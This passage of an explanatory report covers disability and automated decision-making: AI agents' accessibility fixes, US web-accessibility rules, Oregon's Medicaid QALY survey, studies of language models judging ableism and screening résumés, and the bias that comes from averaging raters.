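| | No Skill | General accessibility Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Function tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

With the general Skill, the blind testers reported 32 problems in total instead of 38, but the sites failed far more function tests. Even perfect labels don't make a meal planner useful if it can't save meals. The contrast Skill, which included scripts for measuring colours, broke much less, and the difference in accessibility between the two Skills was too small to be meaningful.

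Some repairs helped one group of disabled people but made websites harder for another to use. To help screen reader users, agents often gave buttons longer hidden names that left out the words shown on the button. The longer name may help a blind user. But someone who controls the computer by voice says the words they can see, and the button may not respond if its hidden name doesn't include them.

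Human developers make these mistakes too, and earlier studies that Huq and colleagues review found AI's code slightly more accessible than people's. AI that repairs a site's own code also has an advantage over an overlay, because a developer can test the changes before visitors see them. Stronger models than those in the study are already available and may do better, but only if someone asks them for accessible code or builds accessibility checks into the agent.

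### The 2024 rule for government websites

In April 2024 the Justice Department adopted a rule under Title II of the ADA that requires state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The first deadline was 24 April 2026. Four days before it, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments serving 50,000 people or more until 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, have until 26 April 2028. Every state has more than 50,000 people, so state Medicaid agencies have the 2027 deadline.

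Those dates still stood in late November, according to Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026). They could move again. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the Justice Department plans to look for ways to make compliance cheaper. The extension left the rest of the rule unchanged, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, and governments' general duties under the ADA still apply. The health department's Section 504 rules also cover websites, and their May 2026 deadline was still in place when the Justice Department postponed its own, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

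The rule covers sites that contractors provide for a government, so a state can't avoid it by buying its benefits portal from a company. Duane Morris' *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Digital Accessibility Deadlines by One Year* (2026) lists online forms and payment portals among the things the rule covers.

### Applying for benefits online

People can be denied benefits because of a faulty online form as well as a faulty formula. Suppose a blind woman has 30 days to show that she is exempt from Medicaid's work requirement. She fills in the state's online form but misses one box and presses "submit". An error message appears in red at the top of the page, but the developer didn't code it so that her screen reader would announce it. She hears nothing and assumes she has finished. A month later the state ends her coverage because it never received her form.

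She could phone instead, if the line is open and the wait is short, or ask someone to fill in the form for her, but a sighted applicant doesn't have to do either.

An agency could find this fault before launch by asking blind people to complete the whole application and to make the mistakes that real applicants make. Huq and colleagues paid their three testers $60 each for 90 minutes. The total, $180, is less than half the price of a year of accessWidget. Repairing any faults the testers find would cost more, but the agency would at least know whether a blind person can apply.

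## Whose judgments set the values: Oregon's Medicaid survey and language models

Nobody can test how bad it is to be unable to walk, or how hurtful a remark about autism is, the way a blind tester can check whether an agency's online form works. Anyone who wants a number for such things has to ask people and combine their answers. Oregon did this around 1990 to decide which treatments Medicaid would pay for, and developers of language models do it when they train on people's ratings. In both cases, most of the people who answer may know little about the disability in question.

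### How Oregon ranked treatments

Oregon wanted to bring more people into Medicaid and cover fewer treatments. A state commission matched each medical condition with a treatment and ranked the pairs by priority. Medicaid would pay for everything above a cut-off line, which could move if the budget changed.

The commission first sorted treatments into broad categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. A treatment that saved a person's life but left them disabled therefore started lower on the list than one that restored them to health. Within the categories, the commission ranked treatments using data on outcomes and weights for different states of health, and it also moved some treatments by hand. The weights came partly from a telephone survey that asked Oregon residents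 about quality of life.

Surveys like this must first divide health into parts. An example in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), a study for Congress, uses physical function, social function, emotional well-being, pain and cognitive ability, each at three levels. That makes 243 (3⁵) possible states of health, far too many to ask about in one phone call, so analysts have to estimate most of the weights from answers about a few states. The choice of parts also matters, since none of the five covers whether a person can decide when to get up or who helps them wash.

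### How a quality-adjusted life year works

Health economists developed the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to compare treatments for very different conditions, and Oregon's calculation was a close relative of it. The QALY multiplies time by a weight, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for death:

QALYs gained = years of life gained × weight for health in those years

In a hypothetical case, a treatment costs $400,000 and gives two people ten more years each. One returns to full health. The other used a wheelchair before the illness and will still use it afterwards, and that state has a survey weight of 0.6 (an invented figure).

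| | Person in full health | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 10 | 10 |
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| QALYs gained | 10 | 6 |
| Cost per QALY | $40,000 | $66,667 |

A payer with a limit of $50,000 per QALY would pay for the first person but not the second. Any weight below 1 shifts the result in the same direction. But payers usually assess a treatment for a whole group of patients, so the discount mainly affects treatments for people who will still be disabled afterwards, such as a drug that prolongs life with muscular dystrophy.

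### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal approval to change its Medicaid programme this way. Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused permission on 3 August 1992, the month after the ADA took effect. HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that the list was based partly on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's.

The department's main evidence was the telephone survey. The department cited research showing that people without a given disability systematically undervalue the lives of people who have it, and the Office of Technology Assessment had found the same bias in Oregon's results. The commission had noticed it too, writing in its own report that people who had experienced a health problem "did not feel it was as severe" as those who had not.

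Oregon's lawyers did not dispute the bias but argued that it had little effect on the list. The state's own analysis suggested a larger effect. When analysts replaced every weight from the survey with 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50, and one moved 161. A service far above the cut-off could move that much without anyone losing treatment. But the department thought unless Oregon funded the whole list every year, the commission probably could not show that the survey had no effect on which conditions Medicaid treated.

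Some of the objections did not concern the survey. The commission had adjusted rankings by hand for "quality of life" and "ability to function", which favoured treatments that restore independence. The list also covered liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis (line 366) but not for those with alcohol-related cirrhosis (line 690). The department could find no medical reason for the difference. It said Oregon could still require evidence that a patient had enough support to stay in alcohol rehabilitation, as Medicare did, and could consider factors such as a procedure's cost.

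Sullivan invited Oregon to try again without the survey weights. The state revised its process, and the Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* notes that the new administration still had concerns about the ADA and asked for more changes, following a Justice Department opinion that January. The refusal stopped one way of setting priorities, but Oregon kept its ranked list.

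### Why the two groups' ratings differ

People who become disabled usually adapt by learning new ways to do things, rearranging their homes and finding other work or pleasures. Someone answering a phone survey who imagines losing the use of their legs probably pictures the terrible first month rather than the tenth year. Their answer may fairly predict how the loss would feel at first but poorly describe their life afterward.

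The gap may have other explanations. A disabled person who calls her life "8 out of 10" may be using the scale differently, or may have lowered her expectations because the help she needs isn't available. People with the most severe conditions may be unable to answer a survey. For some conditions, such as chronic pain, the gap could be reversed, with outsiders giving the higher ratings because they may find the condition hard to imagine.

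Recent research examines the survey questions as well as the ratings. *Psychometric evaluation of the Disability Wellbeing Index (DWI)* points out that two widely used questionnaires, the EQ-5D and AQoL-8D, were designed for the general population and focus mainly on health. It says evaluations of disability services also need to cover things disabled people value, such as dignity, safety and social inclusion. *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions* reports separate surveys that asked Australians with and without disabilities to rank 12 parts of quality of life. Family carers answered for disabled people who could not respond themselves. This includes people the survey would otherwise miss, but it reintroduces an outsider's view of their lives.

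### The economists' defence

Economists who defend the QALY point out that public budgets are limited, so money spent on one patient is not available for another. They argue that a payer that refuses to write down its weights still uses weights, but nobody can examine them. They also argue that taxpayers should decide what the system values because they fund it.

That last argument combines two questions. Taxpayers can reasonably decide how much to spend on health and what to put first. But what living with a wheelchair is like is closer to a matter of fact, and the Oregon survey suggests that people who have never used one tend to misjudge it.

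Critics face a harder problem, because a low weight for disability also makes treatments for it look more valuable. At a weight of 0.6, saving a wheelchair user's life for ten years gains 6 QALYs, and restoring her ability to walk for ten years gains 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. If the payer instead accepts her own rating of, say, 0.95, saving her life gains 9.5 QALYs but restoring her ability to walk gains only 0.5, so her own rating would weaken the case for paying for a treatment she might want.

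One reply is to count every added year of life in full, whatever the person's disability, and to count health improvements separately for the years the person would have lived anyway. Economists call this the equal value of life years gained.

| Treatment for a wheelchair user | QALYs, weight 0.6 | Equal-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years, still using a wheelchair | 6 | 10 |
| Ability to walk for ten years, no longer life | 4 | 4 |
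| Ten more years, able to walk | 10 | 10 |

This removes the discount on saving her life and still gives the second treatment some value. But it gives the first and third treatments the same score, although she might much prefer the third. Defenders of the QALY are right that this loses information, but the loss is probably acceptable if the alternative is to refuse people life-saving treatment because strangers gave their lives a low rating.

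### The 2024 rule on value assessment

Federal law has moved towards the critics' position. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using QALYs, or similar measures that discount life because of disability, as a threshold for Medicare coverage or payment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024), part of the health department's Section 504 rules, goes further. It forbids anyone who receives the department's money from using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal chance of it. State Medicaid agencies receive that money, so the rule would cover a list like Oregon's.

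The wording concerns life extension and is narrower than a ban on QALYs, so it seems to leave room for the equal-value method and for measuring how much a treatment improves someone's health. Whether it applies also depends on how an agency uses the result, since a state that refuses a drug because of a QALY figure may have denied someone a service, but a researcher who publishes the figure has not. The health department still publishes a value per QALY for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

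The value assessment rule has survived the lawsuit that Texas and other states brought against the 2024 rules. On 23 September 2026, at the joint request of the federal government and the states, a federal judge struck out the provisions on serving disabled people in the most integrated setting, including new protections against unnecessary institutionalisation. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the main provisions struck, and the one on value assessment is not among them. The advocacy group DREDF says the order does not affect the rest of the 2024 rules or change *Olmstead*, Section 504 or the ADA. The judge dismissed the states' other claims but left them free to sue again. A further amendment on 30 October, which DREDF (2026) condemns, concerned gender dysphoria.

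Current disputes are mostly about drug prices. PIPC (2026), a group that campaigns against QALYs, objects to GLOBE, a Medicare payment model that refers to prices in other countries. Some of those countries use QALYs to decide what they will pay, so a Medicare price copied from them could carry over the discount. PIPC argues that this appears to break the Affordable Care Act. The argument is plausible, but foreign prices also reflect bargaining power and many other things, and drug companies have their own reasons to oppose a measure that payers use to lower prices. More than thirty years after its survey, Oregon now has what PIPC (2025) calls a statewide ban on QALYs.

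### How language models judge ableism

Federal officials could read Oregon's weights in a list. But when developers train a language model on people's ratings, the raters' views affect parameters throughout the model, and outsiders usually have to infer its values from what it writes.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared AI with disabled people in judging ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. They collected 200 comments, mostly from Twitter and Reddit, of which they classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. Four language models scored each comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. So did 130 disabled people and 60 people without disabilities, each of whom saw up to ten comments. The average scores were:

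| Who scored | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| People without disabilities | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Three toxicity classifiers, simpler programs that websites use to screen comments, did much worse. They gave the ableist comments average toxicity scores of 3.34 to 4.03.

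Among the language models, Gemini rated the comments as less ableist than even people without disabilities did, while Claude rated them as more ableist than disabled people did. A model's average rating can also be close to disabled people's even when its ratings of particular comments are far off. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, and GPT-4 rated it 3.80. The models rated openly hateful comments much as disabled people did, but missed more of the harm in remarks that sound like compliments.

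Overestimating ableism can do harm too. One comment said that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled people gave it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A platform that relied on the models' scores might remove a post by someone objecting to abuse.

The study has weaknesses as a measure of the gap. The human raters read definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models did not, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. Many of the comments were included because disabled people had already complained about them, which probably raised the scores disabled raters gave. Only about six or seven disabled people rated each comment, and all of them lived in the United States. The models date from 2024, so the scores are better evidence of what to test for than of how today's models would do.

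### Explanations and corrections

Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations. They thought the models detected common kinds of ableism but explained them in vague, clinical language. For example, one comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude's explanation was that the comment showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability". A disabled participant gave a more informative explanation, which was that many legally blind people have some sight.

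The models' responses could also be harsher than those of disabled people. Gemini's response called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious". A disabled participant thought people who say this may just not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. A score could not have shown this difference, because Gemini and the participant might both rate the remark as ableist and still answer it differently.

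*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) extends this work to corrections and disabled readers' reactions to them. It describes AI feedback as sometimes informative and sometimes harmful or overreaching. Corrections are particularly risky because a model that rewrites "disabled person" as "person with a disability" may be changing a term the writer chose for themselves.

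In an earlier study, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) tested decisions instead of opinions. They asked GPT-4 to rank a résumé against an otherwise identical copy that added disability-related achievements, such as an award and a scholarship. The model tended to rank the copy lower. Instructions based on principles of disability justice reduced the bias. GPT-4 is an older model, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one.

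### How averaging loses a minority

Suppose that 1,000 people rate how harmful a remark is. The 950 without disabilities give it 2, and the 50 disabled raters give it 8:

mean = (950 × 2 + 50 × 8) ÷ 1,000 = 2.3

If a platform hides remarks that score 5 or more, this one stays up, as it would without the disabled raters' scores. It would also stay up if disabled people made up 16% of the raters, their share of the world's population, because the mean would be just under 3.

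A model trained to minimize squared error on these ratings will predict their mean, 2.3, which is off by 0.3 for each of the 950 and by 5.7 for each of the 50. The training has worked as intended, and the model's typical error would look excellent in a report.

Language models often learn from choices between two replies, which can lose a minority more completely. Say 95% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. In a standard method, developers train a second model to give each reply a reward, so that the difference between the rewards matches the odds:

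reward for A − reward for B = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.9

If developers then train the language model only to earn the highest reward, it will give reply A every time, including to the people who preferred B. Developers usually also limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour, so in practice it may not always give A, but training still pushes it toward A.

Averaging is useful because it cancels out careless or eccentric answers, but it does damage when a whole group differs for a reason. The example is also more extreme than the typical case. In Phutane and colleagues' study, the two groups' average toxicity scores for ableist comments were 6.01 and 7.07, and weighting them by population would give about 6.2. Averaging loses the most when outsiders think a remark is kind.

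### Treviranus on people far from the average

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, thinks the problem goes beyond who does the rating. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, she describes decades of asking people what they need to thrive and take part fully. When she plots the answers, 80% of the points cluster in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are scattered over the remaining 80%. Disabled people's needs are mostly far from the middle and from each other.

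Her figures give a rough idea of what this means for a program that makes predictions about a person from similar people:

density in the middle = 80 ÷ 20 = 4

density at the edge = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

Someone in the middle of the data distribution has 16 times as many people nearby as someone at the edge, and doubling the amount of data doesn't change that ratio. This is why Treviranus (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* that even full and fair representation in the data would not be enough. She adds that risk assessors will dismiss harm to disabled people as anecdotal when they weigh it against benefits to the majority.

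Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a 2019 warning that AI may treat disabled people as outliers and overlook them, even when the data includes them. The AI Now Institute (2019) notes that people with the same disability can have very different lives, depending on their race, class and gender.

Treviranus sometimes overstates her case, as when she writes that statistical conclusions hold only for the average. Doubling the data doubles the number of people near the edge, even though their share stays the same. That may be enough to make good predictions about them, though often not about the people furthest from the average. Training on the Euphonia recordings, for example, cut a Google recogniser's errors on impaired speech by about a third, but the recogniser still did badly with the most severely impaired speakers, as one would expect from her argument.

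She calls AI life-changing when it turns speech, images or sound into a form a disabled person can use. She proposes building systems that look for missing perspectives instead of repeating common patterns. So far this is more a research programme than a method an agency could adopt.

### Giving disabled raters more weight

The simplest remedy for averaging is to count some ratings more than others. If each of the 50 disabled raters in the example counts 19 times, the two groups have equal influence:

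(950 × 2 + 50 × 19 × 8) ÷ (950 + 50 × 19) = 5.0

This is enough for the platform to hide the remark. Giving disabled raters more weight wouldn't always make moderation stricter. They saw almost no ableism in the post about the slur, so giving their ratings more weight would help keep that post up.

There is some evidence for this approach with other groups. Phutane and colleagues cite a study in which models did better when the ratings came from specialised pools of African American or queer raters. The approach may work for disability too, but the study doesn't show that, because disabled people are a varied group. For a remark about blind people, the extra weight should presumably go to blind raters, and a pool of 50 disabled people might include only a few.

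Small pools also give unreliable averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 50 raters has a typical error of 2.5 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.35, while the average of six has an error of about 1. Giving a small group extra weight magnifies that error along with the group's view. The data don't show that 19 is the right number, so someone has to decide how much more weight to give the people a remark is about than the other raters.

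### Separate models and personal settings

A developer could instead train a model to predict each group's judgment separately. For the remark in the example, it would predict 2 for people without disabilities and 8 for disabled people. A moderator would then see the disagreement and have to choose openly which figure to act on.

It is hard to decide how many groups to have. Phutane and colleagues' comments targeted nine kinds of disability, which a person may have in any combination, and 56% of the disabled participants reported more than one disability. If each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations were a separate group, most groups would have no raters. With broader groups, the model averages again, this time over disabled people. Its prediction of what "a blind person" thinks can also become a stereotype if developers use it as a reason not to ask any blind people.

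Personal settings let each user apply her own judgment instead of a group's. She could choose how strictly to filter comments in her own feed, or tell a writing assistant which words she uses for her disability. Such settings work well when the result affects only the user, as when a blind man wants an app to describe strangers' clothes. They can't settle whether a platform removes a post for everyone, how an employer ranks applicants or which treatments Medicaid covers. They also take effort to find and adjust, and may reveal a person's disability to the company that stores them.

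### Design led by disabled people

In all of these methods, the developer decides what to ask. Disabled people who lead a project can change the question. Participants in Phutane and colleagues' study wanted explanations that would teach the person who made the remark, which reweighting scores from 1 to 10 could not have produced. Phutane and colleagues also gathered more than 800 explanations from disabled people and suggest using them to train smaller, specialised models, but they did not test whether this works.

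UPIAS made the same objection in 1975 to the Disability Alliance's payment figures, which experts had worked on before the Alliance involved disabled people. A company that asks disabled people to rate a finished model's output is in much the same position as the Alliance.

When disabled people lead design, those who already do a lot of unpaid work for disability organisations may end up doing more, which is one reason to pay them, as the Speech Accessibility Project did for recordings. Those with the time and confidence to join a design team may not represent someone with a severe intellectual disability who lives in an institution. Disabled designers still need data and tests to find out whether their system works for people unlike themselves.

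### Canada's standard on accessible AI

Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). According to the agency's *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, it is the country's first national standard specifically on accessible AI. The agency aims for disabled people to make up at least 30% of the technical experts who write its standards.

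The standard turns her argument into a definition. "Statistical discrimination" is the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and the standard separates it from biased data because proportional representation cannot cure it. Organisations that follow the standard must:

- involve disabled people in governance and decisions throughout a system's life, and pay those who test it
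- report how well the system works for disabled people separately from everyone else
- avoid judging risks only by their effect on the majority
- get informed consent before using AI to help make decisions about disabled people, and offer an equivalent alternative.

Reporting accuracy separately for disabled people reveals errors that an overall average can hide. If a system is wrong about 10 of 950 people without disabilities and 20 of 50 disabled people, it is right 97% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for disabled people. But the 60% is also an average. The system could be wrong about both of the deafblind people among the 50, and two people are too few to give a reliable error rate.

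The requirement for an alternative doesn't depend on measuring error rates. A person can ask for a decision without AI, or for a human to oversee and verify the AI's decision, and the alternative must be as timely and convenient as the automated process. In the standard's example for assistive technology, anyone offered an AI sign language interpreter should be able to switch to a human at any time.

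This standard would give someone facing an allocation formula more than most people in Arkansas or Australia had. It would be expensive, since an agency would need enough staff to decide cases as quickly as its software does. The human's decision may also be no better, because assessors can be inconsistent and can share the public's low opinion of disabled lives. The standard's strongest feature is that it lets the person choose between the risks of a human decision and those of an automated one.

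The standard is voluntary, and the agency has no power to enforce it. Its drafters emphasised process and outcomes over precise technical tests because disabled people's needs vary widely and AI changes quickly. This makes the standard adaptable but leaves organisations a lot of room to decide that they have complied.

### When disabled people disagree

Someone could object that disabled people don't share a single set of judgments that could be put into a system. Phutane and colleagues found that their disabled participants differed in how they rated ableism. One thought that a question is not offensive if the person asking really wants to understand. Another, responding to a question about how wheelchair users urinate, asked whether the questioner would like to share such intimate details. Disabled people also differ over whether to say "disabled person" or "person with a disability".

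An average over disabled raters can hide such differences, just as the larger average did. The mean is 8 if all 50 give a remark 8, and also if 30 give it 10 and 20 give it 5, but in the second case the raters substantially disagree. A developer should therefore keep the individual ratings and report how far apart they are.

The objection doesn't justify going back to the general public's average, because people without disabilities also disagree among themselves. Their ratings in the study were slightly more spread out than disabled people's, though the figures mix differences between raters with differences between comments. Members of a group can disagree with each other and still know something that outsiders don't. Oregon residents who had lived with a health problem presumably didn't all rate it the same, yet they tended to find it less severe than others expected.

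Some decisions don't require people to agree on how good life with a disability is. The 2024 rule bars a state from discounting a year of a wheelchair user's life, however people rate that life. The résumé test is similar, because people who disagree about much else in disability politics can still agree that an extra award should not lower an applicant's rank.
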